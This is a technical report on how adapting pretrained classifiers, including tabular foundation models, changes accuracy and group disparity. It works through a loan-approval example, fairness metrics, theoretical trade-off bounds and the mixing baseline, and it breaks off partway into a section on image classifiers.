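# Accuracy and group disparity when pretrained classifiers are adapted

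## Pretrained classifiers, ways to adapt them, and measures of disparity

A classifier assigns labels to cases, such as whether an email is spam or whether a loan applicant will repay. A pretrained classifier is one that its developers have already trained on large, general data. Adaptation is any way of putting such a model to a new task. It changes both how often the model is right and how its mistakes are distributed across groups of people, and one can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a bank that adapts a model to its own customers may make fewer bad loans overall but turn away more young applicants who would have repaid. Researchers call such a difference between groups a disparity, and they call the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age, the sensitive attribute.

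The bank will serve as the running example. It has a table of past borrowers, one per row, with columns such as income, employment and existing debt. The last column is the label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. For a new applicant, the bank can fill in every column except the label. The traditional approach is to train a model from scratch on this table, most likely an ensemble of decision trees. The alternative is to start from a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. Two well-known examples, TabPFN and TabICL, were trained on synthetic tables, and a third, TabDPT, was trained on real ones. Such a model provides a general procedure for inferring a missing label from labelled rows, whatever the columns mean. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*,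 studied all three on eight tasks, two of which resemble the bank's. One is to predict from American survey data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other is to classify about a thousand people as good or bad credit risks.

The model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, which must then be turned into a decision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) does this by setting the prediction Ŷ to 1 when the score R exceeds a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. If the bank lowers t, it lends to more people who will repay and also to more who won't. All the measures of disparity below depend on t, so *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) works through a mortgage example at three operating points.

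### Four routes from the pretrained model to a prediction

The simplest way to adapt a model is in-context learning, which leaves its weights (the numbers set by pretraining) unchanged. The bank supplies its labelled rows and the new applicant's unlabelled row in one input, and the model outputs a probability of repayment in a single pass. Once the labelled rows are removed, the model retains nothing about the bank's customers. Software for these models still has a "fit" command, kept from older tools, but Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who built TabTune, a library for adapting tabular models, explain that it only supplies the rows as context. The bank therefore influences the predictions mainly through its choice of rows. The version of TabPFN that Kenfack and colleagues used takes at most 10,000 rows, so a bank with more has to choose which borrowers to leave out. Language models can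 be used in the same way if someone writes the rows as sentences in the prompt.

Papers on tabular models often call this "zero-shot" prediction, which misleads readers who know the term from image models. Tanna and colleagues use it to mean only that the model's weights are not updated; the model still receives labelled rows from the new task, possibly thousands of them. An image–text model, which matches pictures against written descriptions, gets no labelled examples in zero-shot use. It receives only a picture and the names of the classes, and predicts the name that fits the picture best.

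Full supervised fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The bank feeds in a batch of labelled rows, and a loss function measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true labels. The usual choice, cross-entropy, grows steeply as the predicted probability of the true label falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The weights are adjusted by a small step, and the process repeats with the next batch, going through the table several times. In the notation of *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the model starts at the pretrained weights Φ₀ and ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. The result is a second complete model, so a bank that wants one for mortgages and another for credit cards must store both in full. Models built for in-context learning need labelled context even during training,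 so for some of them TabTune splits each batch in two and uses the first half as context for predicting the second.

This loss has no term for group membership. Equally confident correct predictions lower it by the same amount whether the applicant is older or younger, so any effect on disparity, good or bad, is a by-product.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a restricted form of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, so that a pair of small matrices can express it. Take one layer of the network, which turns an input vector x into Wx, where W is a matrix of weights with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces this with

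h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

W stays frozen. The matrix A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to d. The constant α sets the weight of the added term. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the pretrained one. The gradient steps then proceed as in ordinary fine-tuning but update only A and B. For a layer with d = k = 512 and r = 8, this trains 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144, or about 3% (own calculation). TabTune defaults to r = 8 and α = 16, which doubles the added term.

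Once training ends, the bank can add (α/r)BA to W and run the model as fast as before. It can also keep a single copy of W and swap in one small pair of matrices for mortgages and another for credit cards. In the TabTune paper, Tanna and colleagues print the equation with the shapes of A and B reversed, so the product doesn't fit W. More important, TabTune switches to full fine-tuning when it can't insert LoRA into a model, as happens with TabPFN, so a run that requested LoRA may have changed the original weights.

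Meta-learning also changes the model's weights, but it uses training data in a different form. The bank draws many small episodes from its table, each with a support set and a separate query set. The model receives the support rows with their labels and the query rows without them. The loss compares its predictions for the query rows with their true labels, and a gradient step then updates the weights. For TabICL, TabTune uses 48 support rows and 32 query rows by default, and it discards any episode whose query set contains a class that the support set lacks. This trains the model on the same task it will perform in use, predicting new rows from a handful of labelled ones.

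Another version adapts by gradient steps inside each episode instead of by context. It is the one on which Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, build. Here the episodes come from different but related tasks, for instance the bank's various branches. Starting from shared weights θ, one step on K examples from branch i gives adapted weights

θᵢ′ = θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that branch and η the size of the step. K new examples from the same branch then show how well θᵢ′ performs. Finally the procedure moves the shared starting point, with a step size β, so that the adapted versions would have done better:

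θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Slack and colleagues also add a fairness term to the loss, which both formulas leave out. They compare θ to a base camp from which several nearby peaks are quick to climb. A new branch with a dozen borrowers would need only a few training steps of its own, starting from θ.

The bank can combine LoRA with meta-learning, because LoRA limits which weights can change during training, while meta-learning determines what the training episodes look like. TabTune offers LoRA with either ordinary fine-tuning or episodic training.

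### From two confusion tables to the measures of disparity

Whichever route the bank takes, it can compare the resulting predictions with true outcomes. The usual measures of disparity depend only on the joint distribution of the true label, the prediction and the sensitive attribute, not on the features or the model's inner workings. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. A researcher can use them to compare an untouched model with a fine-tuned one on equal terms, but they can't distinguish between two models that produce identical counts for quite different reasons.

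A confusion table holds these counts. Suppose the bank tests its adapted model on 100 past borrowers over the age of 25 and 100 aged 25 or under. It has to use past borrowers because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The positive label, 1, means repayment, and a positive prediction means the applicant gets the loan. The counts are made up, and all figures computed from them are this report's own calculations.

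| Group | True outcome | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Repaid | 54 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| Older | Defaulted | 12 false positives | 28 true negatives |
| Younger | Repaid | 32 true positives | 8 false negatives |
| Younger | Defaulted | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

The counts give four rates for each group. The formulas come from AIF360, an open-source library of fairness measures, where TP, FP, TN and FN stand for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

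| Rate | Formula | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone in the group | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The selection-rate gap compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, regardless of who deserved one:

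selection-rate gap = |selection rate of older − selection rate of younger| = |0.66 − 0.38| = 0.28

A gap of zero is demographic parity. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact among the other names for this condition. Some authors use a ratio instead of a difference. Slack and colleagues divide the protected group's rate by the other group's, which here gives 0.38 / 0.66 = 0.58. The ideal ratio is 1.

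The true-positive-rate gap looks only at people who did repay:

true-positive-rate gap = |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.10

The model rejects one in ten of the older borrowers who would repay and two in ten of the younger ones. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity", meaning that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups. The test includes only 40 younger repayers, so one more refusal among them would lower their approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, and small differences in this measure deserve little weight. The measure also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the bank had framed the task as predicting default, the true positives would be the defaulters the model caught, 70% of the older and 90% of the younger. The gap would then be 0.20 for the same decisions, while the selection-rate gap would stay at 0.28.

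Equalized odds is the stricter condition that both the true-positive rates and the false-positive rates match. In the definition of Hardt and colleagues, prediction and sensitive attribute are independent given the true label. That makes two gaps, 0.10 and 0.20 in the example, and there is more than one way to boil them down to a single equalized-odds gap:

larger of the two = max(0.10, 0.20) = 0.20

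average of the two = ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15

Fairlearn, another open-source library, returns the larger gap by default and the average of the two on request. AIF360 has separate functions for both, along with a signed average in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. If the younger group's false-positive rate were 0.40 instead of 0.10, its true-positive rate would be 0.10 lower than the other group's and its false-positive rate 0.10 higher, so the signed average would be zero despite both gaps.

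Papers define "EOD" differently. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) it is the larger of the two gaps, so the bank's model would score 0.20. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) defines it as their average, 0.15. Kenfack and colleagues add the two gaps to get 0.30, then multiply by 100 for readability. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) EOD means equal opportunity difference, which is the true-positive-rate gap alone, 0.10; that paper calls the average AOD. The same classifier can therefore have an EOD anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the definition. Tanna and colleagues use EOD for equalized odds but give no formula. Many of their values are below the true-positive-rate gap for the same model, which rules out both a maximum and a sum. One value is less than half of that gap, which also rules out an average of absolute gaps.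 A signed average would fit, but this is a guess, so their EOD figures are safe to compare only with one another.

Worst-group accuracy is not a gap at all:

worst-group accuracy = min(0.82, 0.86) = 0.82

The older group is the worse served by this measure, although it gets far more loans and its members who would repay get them more often. The model lends to 12 older people who default, and those mistakes lower the group's accuracy as much as 12 wrongful refusals would. Worst-group accuracy is useful alongside the gaps because it does not rise when a gap closes through levelling down, where the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

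With more than two groups, whether they come from one attribute or from several combined, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest.

### Base rates and the Pareto frontier

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. In the example it is 0.60 for the older borrowers and 0.40 for the younger. Adaptation can't alter it, since it belongs to the people in the test and not to the model, but it feeds into the selection rate all the same. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives the identity:

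selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

For the older group this is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66, as before. A model that made no mistakes would have a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it would select 60% of the older applicants and 40% of the younger. Its selection-rate gap would be 0.20, while its true-positive-rate and equalized-odds gaps would both be zero. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out this perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They add that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. The case for demographic parity is strongest where the labels are suspect, for example because past discrimination made it harder for one group to repay, since equalized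 odds relies on the recorded labels being sound. A selection-rate gap means little without the base rates, and selection-rate gaps from different datasets are hardly comparable.

Adaptation can change both accuracy and disparity, so researchers need to compare classifiers on both. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other dominates. Among these, improving one measure means worsening the other. The bank's model has an overall accuracy of 0.84 and a selection-rate gap of 0.28. Suppose that other settings yield a second model with 0.82 and 0.15, and a third with 0.80 and 0.20. The second dominates the third because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgment about whether two more points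 of accuracy justify 13 more points of disparity. Kenfack and colleagues trace such frontiers by running each of their methods at many strengths and plotting the results. A frontier traced this way includes only the classifiers that researchers have tried, and a better method may later improve on it. It also applies to only one disparity measure at a time, so a model on the frontier for the selection-rate gap can fall well short of the frontier for the true-positive-rate gap.

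## When a smaller disparity must cost accuracy

Better methods can improve on the best tradeoffs between accuracy and disparity found in experiments, but when disparity is measured as the gap in selection rates, arithmetic sets a limit that no adaptation method can beat.

### The lower bound for equal selection rates

Call the two groups A and B. Within a group, the selection rate differs from the base rate only because of mistakes. Each false positive pushes the selection rate up and each false negative pulls it down. Since the two kinds can cancel, the difference is never larger than the group's error rate:

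|base rate − selection rate| ≤ error

Now go from A's base rate to B's in three steps, by way of the two selection rates. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is no longer than the detour:

|base rate A − base rate B| ≤ |base rate A − selection rate A| + |selection rate A − selection rate B| + |selection rate B − base rate B|

The first and last steps are at most the two error rates, and the middle step is the selection-rate gap. Rearranging gives

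error(A) + error(B) ≥ |base rate A − base rate B| − selection-rate gap

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for every classifier, regardless of which features it uses or how it processes them.

Suppose the bank's two groups are the same size, and 50% of A and 30% of B would repay. (The figures are this report's own calculations.) A perfect classifier lends to exactly those people, so the gap between the groups' lending rates is 0.20. If the bank insists on a gap of zero, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20, so they average at least 0.10 and accuracy is capped at 90%. The bank can reach this cap by lending to 40% of each group. It then turns away 10 of every 100 members of A who would have repaid, and lends to 10 of every 100 members of B who will default. Lending to 50% of each group, or to 30% of each, also gives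 90% accuracy overall, but all the mistakes fall on one group, whose accuracy drops to 80%. The 30% policy is levelling down, since A loses 20 loans per 100 people and B gains none. If the bank only halves the gap, to 0.10, the cap rises to 95%.

The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If A made up 90% of applicants, the bank could decide perfectly for A and lend to 50% of B. Overall accuracy would be 98%, but accuracy for B would still be 80%. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can be low even when error in a minority group is high. When selection rates are equal, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates.

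This bound constrains only classifiers that are quite accurate. In the bank's confusion tables above, the two groups' error rates add up to 0.32. With a gap of zero, they would have to add up to at least 0.20, the difference in base rates. The bound therefore allows the bank to close its gap and become more accurate at the same time.

The same is true of a standard benchmark. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They then added an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer, and penalized the first network when the adversary succeeded. A moderate penalty reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error from 15.7% to only 16.6%. A penalty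 ten times stronger reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, and raised the error to 20.1%. At the moderate setting, the bound implies that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.165 (own calculation), but the actual sum was 0.295. The errors in this experiment come mostly from the difficulty of predicting income, and the large increase in error under the stronger penalty reflects the method more than any theorem.

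### Equalized odds and imperfect prediction

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, so requiring equalized odds can reduce accuracy only when prediction is imperfect. Hardt and colleagues worked out how large the reduction is when the bank adjusts only its decisions and leaves the trained model unchanged.

Their method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. To close only the true-positive-rate gap, the bank chooses a threshold for each group so that both curves are at the same height. Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may meet only at the useless ends, where the bank lends to nobody or to everybody. The bank can reach more points by randomizing. It sets two thresholds for a group, lends to everyone above the upper one,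 refuses everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for those in between. This lets it reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve. After such lines have replaced any dips in the curves, the best rates that both groups can share lie on the lower curve at each false-positive rate, so the group that the model predicts worse limits the rates for both.

The bank's confusion tables show how much accuracy is lost by reducing the disparity when only yes-or-no predictions are available (own calculations). The most accurate point that both groups can reach has a false-positive rate of 0.28 and a true-positive rate of 0.84. To reach it, the bank refuses one in 15 of the older applicants whom the model approved and lends to one in five of the younger applicants whom the model rejected. Accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.78, and worst-group accuracy from 0.82 to 0.77.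 If the bank closes only the true-positive-rate gap, it refuses one in nine of the approved older applicants, and accuracy falls only to 0.82. This too is levelling down, since no younger applicant gains a loan.

If the bank had scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, it could choose the most promising of the rejected applicants and would lose less. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of the chance of repayment, no other method of meeting either condition beats setting thresholds on that score. If the score is only close to the best, thresholds on it lose only slightly more.

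"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. It assumes that a loan is profitable if the borrower's chance of not defaulting is above 82%. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal true-positive rates earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. These are shares of profit, not accuracies, because a bad loan cost the lender about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one. The single threshold also made it much harder for Black applicants who would not default to get a loan.

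*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to the coin flip because the bank ignores the score between the two thresholds, even if the score is accurate. It adds that members of one group may have no way to get the odds of approval that members of another group have.

### Which decisions are cheapest to change

Exact parity is seldom the aim in practice. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, asked what the best classifier looks like when a partial reduction will do. Let p(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x repays, and g(x) the probability that this applicant belongs to the older group. With equal-sized groups and accuracy as the goal, their rule for narrowing the selection-rate gap is to lend when

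p(x) > ½ + λ(g(x) − ½)

where λ sets how hard the bank pushes. If the model knows each applicant's age group, g(x) is 1 or 0 and the rule reduces to two fixed thresholds. With λ = 0.2 these are 0.6 for older applicants and 0.4 for younger ones (own calculation). If it doesn't, the threshold varies from person to person, rising with how strongly the other features suggest an older applicant. For the true-positive-rate gap, the correction multiplies p(x) instead of shifting the threshold. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives corrections of the same kind for several attributes at once, and shows that training with a suitable cost for each person's errors leads to the same optimum.

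How much accuracy such a rule loses depends on whose decisions it reverses. Refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10, because the refusal is right 45% of the time. Refusing someone with a 95% chance lowers it by 0.90 (own calculations). The best rule reverses borderline decisions first, so the first reductions in the gap lose little accuracy and later ones lose at least as much per point. Menon and Williamson proved that the frontier has this convex shape for the selection-rate difference, but the proof doesn't extend to the ratio.

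They also traced the loss of accuracy to the overlap between predicting repayment and predicting age. If the features that predict repayment are poor predictors of age, the most accurate classifier already has a small gap, and the bank can require a gap that small without losing accuracy. The loss is large when the people most likely to repay are also the most clearly recognizable as older. Changing λ requires no retraining, so anyone with a pretrained model and estimates of the two probabilities can trace the trade-off curve by moving thresholds.

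### Calibration against equal error rates

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions on group disparity at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition, calibration within groups, requires that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 are truly positive, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for truly negative people.

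The reason takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate b. If positives average u and negatives average v in both groups, then

b·u + (1 − b)·v = b

must hold for two different values of b. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Near misses don't escape either, since Kleinberg and colleagues showed that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

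Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), gave a version for yes-or-no predictions. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and

false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

The dispute was over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics pointed out that its error rates differed between racial groups, while defenders pointed out that its calibration was equal. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true-positive rates were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants (own calculation).

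The bank faces the same conflict. Before its adjustment for equalized odds, 82% of the approved older borrowers and 84% of the approved younger ones repaid. Afterwards, 82% and 67% did (own calculations). Researchers who report both calibration and equalized odds after adaptation shouldn't expect both disparities to disappear, however good the method.

### When the labels or the features are at fault

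All these losses of accuracy are measured against the recorded labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), argue that this is circular when the labels are themselves unfair, as when they record past hiring decisions. In the earlier example, the groups had recorded base rates of 50% and 30%. If half of each group is in fact qualified, but the records wrongly mark 20 in every 100 members of B as unqualified, a classifier that reproduces the records is 100% accurate against them and 90% accurate against the truth. One that identifies the truly qualified has no gap, and is 90% accurate against the records and 100% accurate against the truth (own calculations). A researcher with only the records would report that closing the gap had lowered accuracy by 10 points.

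Wick and colleagues tested the idea on data simulated from COMPAS, where they could keep the true labels and corrupt a copy. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when judged on the corrupted labels but more accurate when judged on the true ones. They assumed that true labels don't depend on group membership, and they say their conclusion doesn't hold where this is false. A random classifier is also fair by their measure, so parity alone doesn't make a classifier accurate.

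Few real datasets have both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) used one such dataset, on school performance, and trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. The usual trade-off appeared on biased test labels and reversed on unbiased ones. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) calls the trade-off tautological when accuracy is scored on labels that encode past unfairness.

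The remedy depends on what went wrong with the data. *How to be fair?* (2024) reexamined the experiments of Wick and colleagues and found that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, corrected for skewed sampling but not for wrong labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead alters the data to approximate a hypothetical fair world, which requires deciding what that world would look like. For the bank, a default is a recorded event rather than someone's opinion, so there is less reason to think the labels are wrong than in hiring, even if past discrimination caused some of the defaults.

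Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They take the labels as correct and suppose that the features are noisier for one group, which makes its positives and negatives harder to tell apart. In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Unqualified and qualified people average 0 and 4 in the privileged group, and 1 and 4 in the other. The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, which wrongly reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people, respectively. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but raises that group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the first cutoff to 2.5 also equalizes them but raises the privileged group's overall error rate from 2.3% to 3.7% (own calculations, with as many qualified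 as unqualified people in each group).

Dutta and colleagues proved that one can always construct ideal data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the second group would average 0 instead of 1. The proof doesn't show that this ideal matches reality, and many other constructions are possible. Their result on collecting more data is more practical. A new feature makes a group easier to classify exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. A bank that obtained rent payment records for younger applicants might therefore move the frontier outwards.

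### Four public programmes with almost no cost

Even when there is a trade-off on the frontier, disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy if the model is inside the frontier, and with little loss where the frontier is nearly flat. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much accuracy was lost by reducing disparity in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of cases. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

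| Setting | Cases selected | Groups compared | Base rate | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to prevent jail bookings, Kansas | 500 | Race | 12% | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | Neighbourhood income | 43% | 0.47 |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to grade | 25% | 0.71 |
| Classroom projects at risk of going unfunded | 1,000 | School poverty | 24% | 0.83 |

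They measured accuracy as precision among the selected cases and disparity as the ratio of the groups' true-positive rates. To remove the disparity, they gave each group its own threshold but kept the total number selected the same. They chose models and thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a working programme would have to. Before adjustment, every setting had a large disparity. In the Kansas data, the selected models' true-positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Adjustment brought that ratio close to 1. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. A more elaborate approach, choosing the best model for each group separately, did no better and did worse for the small Hispanic group.

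The p-values show only that the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and each setting had just five to ten test periods. The small size of the changes is better evidence. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a short list helps because likely positives are plentiful just above and just below the cutoff, so replacing a few people from one group with people from another loses little accuracy. This fits Menon and Williamson's analysis, in which reversing borderline decisions has little effect on accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with room for more people, and where the features predict much worse for one group. They also equalized true-positive rates, which are already equal under a perfect classifier, so their results don't contradict the lower bound for selection rates.

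### What to expect from adaptation

Adaptation can't alter base rates, so the lower bound stays the same. If the adapted model ranks applicants better within each group, it moves towards the frontier, and accuracy and the equalized-odds gap can improve together. The selection-rate gap may rise or fall, because it must approach the difference in base rates as errors disappear. With base rates of 50% and 30% and groups of equal size, a model with 95% accuracy must have a selection-rate gap between 0.10 and 0.30 (own calculation). If the model started at 85% accuracy with a gap of 0.05, the gap would at least double by the time accuracy reached 95%.

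Adaptation can also shift the scores without changing the ranking, for example because repayment is rarer in the new data than in the old. Accuracy and disparity change, but a different threshold on the original model would have given the same result. If the original model was already on the frontier, the shift moves it along the frontier. Researchers can check whether adaptation improved the model or only shifted its scores by varying the group thresholds on both versions and comparing the two curves, instead of one point from each.

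A model can also move away from the frontier, losing accuracy without reducing disparity, or reducing disparity less than a threshold change would have for the same loss of accuracy. This can be hard to notice when disparity has fallen, so later sections compare results with the mixing baseline and with well-tuned simple models.

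## How a worse classifier can appear fairer

If a bank lends to every applicant, the selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate are all 1 in both of its age groups, so the gaps between the groups are zero. If it refuses everyone, all three rates are 0 and the gaps are still zero. Each policy is a constant classifier, which ignores its input and gives every applicant the same answer. Its accuracy is the share of labels that match that answer, which is 50% for either policy because half the people in the bank's test data repaid.

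On real data, a constant classifier can be accurate and show no group disparity. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of the more common label in five widely used datasets: 54.5% in COMPAS, 70.0% in the German credit data, 75.2% in Adult, 82.8% in a survey of American medical care and 87.3% in a Portuguese bank's marketing records. On the marketing records, a program that always answers "no" is 87.3% accurate and has no gap in any of the three rates. Few researchers compare their methods with a constant classifier. According to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), only four publications did so, while 254 of 308 experiments compared a new method with the unmodified model and 13 with a random baseline.

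Lending to everyone removes the other gaps but raises the accuracy gap from 0.04 to 0.20 (own calculation), because the decision is right for 60% of the older applicants and 40% of the younger. For any constant classifier, the accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates.

### The mixing baseline

Between the original model and the constant classifier lies a range of models that anyone can build. For each applicant, the bank keeps the model's prediction with probability 1 − q and otherwise substitutes a fixed answer c, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. If r is a group's selection, true-positive or false-positive rate, the new rate is

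r′ = (1 − q)r + qc

The term qc is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

new gap = (1 − q) × old gap

The equalized-odds gap shrinks by the same factor, whether it is the larger of two gaps or their average. Accuracy falls as well. If the model's accuracy is a, and a share m of the labels equals c, then

new accuracy = a − q(a − m)

On a plot of accuracy against disparity, these models form a straight line from the original model to the constant classifier. This line is the mixing baseline. If the bank replaces half its predictions, its selection-rate gap falls from 0.28 to 0.14 and its accuracy from 0.84 to 0.67 (own calculation). A method on or below this line is no better at reducing disparity than random substitution.

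The effect on the ratio of selection rates, however, depends on the fixed answer. If the fixed answer is a refusal, both rates shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.58. If it is a loan, the ratio rises to 0.83 when q is one half (own calculation).

The baseline is harder to beat when the fixed answer is more common among the labels, because mixing then loses less accuracy. The bank loses 17 points of accuracy when it halves its gaps by mixing, so almost any sensible method will do better. A model with 90% accuracy on the marketing records would lose only 1.35 points (own calculation). A method that halved the gap there but lost two points would sound impressive and be worse than random substitution. The adversary that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult easily beats the baseline. Its error at the moderate setting was 16.6%, whereas mixing would have had an error of about 23% for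 the same reduction in the gap (own calculation).

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this baseline into a test and applied it to 12 methods for reducing disparity. The trade-off was worse than the baseline in 15% of cases, and in another 34% the method lowered accuracy and increased disparity. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 17 methods, eight tasks and seven kinds of model, running each combination 50 times. Accuracy and fairness both got worse in 25% of cases. Reweighing beat the baseline or improved both measures in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for the weakest method.

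The results also depended on how disparity was measured. One method reassigns uncertain predictions to close the selection-rate gap. It made both accuracy and disparity worse in only 1.3% of cases when disparity was measured by that gap, but in 22.6% when it was measured by the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps. Results were poorest on the marketing records, where always giving the same answer is already so accurate that the baseline is hard to beat.

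An adapted model can drift towards giving every applicant the same answer without anyone intending it. If fine-tuning on a few rows teaches a model little more than that most borrowers repay, the model will approve nearly everyone and the gaps between groups will shrink. The same check therefore applies to the TabTune results in the next section.

### Splitting a gap reduction into losses and gains

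Suppose that adaptation changes the true-positive rates from 90% in the better-served group and 70% in the other to 78% and 72%. The gap falls from 20 points to 6, and the reduction of 14 has two parts:

(90 − 78) + (72 − 70) = 12 + 2

Twelve of the 14 points come from levelling down. A change to 90% and 84% would have produced the same gap entirely through the worse-served group's gain, and readers can't tell the two cases apart if a paper reports only the gap. If both groups lose accuracy, the second part is negative, and the better-served group has lost more than the whole reduction in the gap.

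The split doesn't show whether the loss was necessary. In programmes with a fixed number of places, like those Rodolfa and colleagues studied, one group can gain places only if another gives some up. The split also doesn't detect every kind of deterioration. If the bank replaces a random 70% of its predictions with loans, true-positive rates of 90% and 70% become 97% and 91% (own calculation). The gap again falls to 6 points, and both groups appear to gain. But the bank also lends to more people who will default, which shows up only in its false-positive rates and accuracy.

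A selection-rate gap can't be split into losses and gains without first deciding whether selection is a benefit. A higher true-positive rate means that the model serves the group's positive members better, because a true positive is a correct decision, but a higher selection rate may reflect better decisions or worse ones. Being selected for a loan is usually a benefit, although a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one whom the bank refused. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give a face recognition example in which a match can harm or help the person, depending on the use. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, while a missed match can lead to deportation when officials check that people are complying with visa conditions.

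### Image classifiers that got worse for both groups

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) made an early study of the group accuracies behind these gaps in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a pretrained image network, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognize attributes such as smiling, eyeglasses and blond hair. The sensitive attribute was whether annotators had labelled the person male. For each method, they averaged results over 13 attributes whose labels were about equally reliable for both groups, using the point in training where worst-group accuracy was highest.

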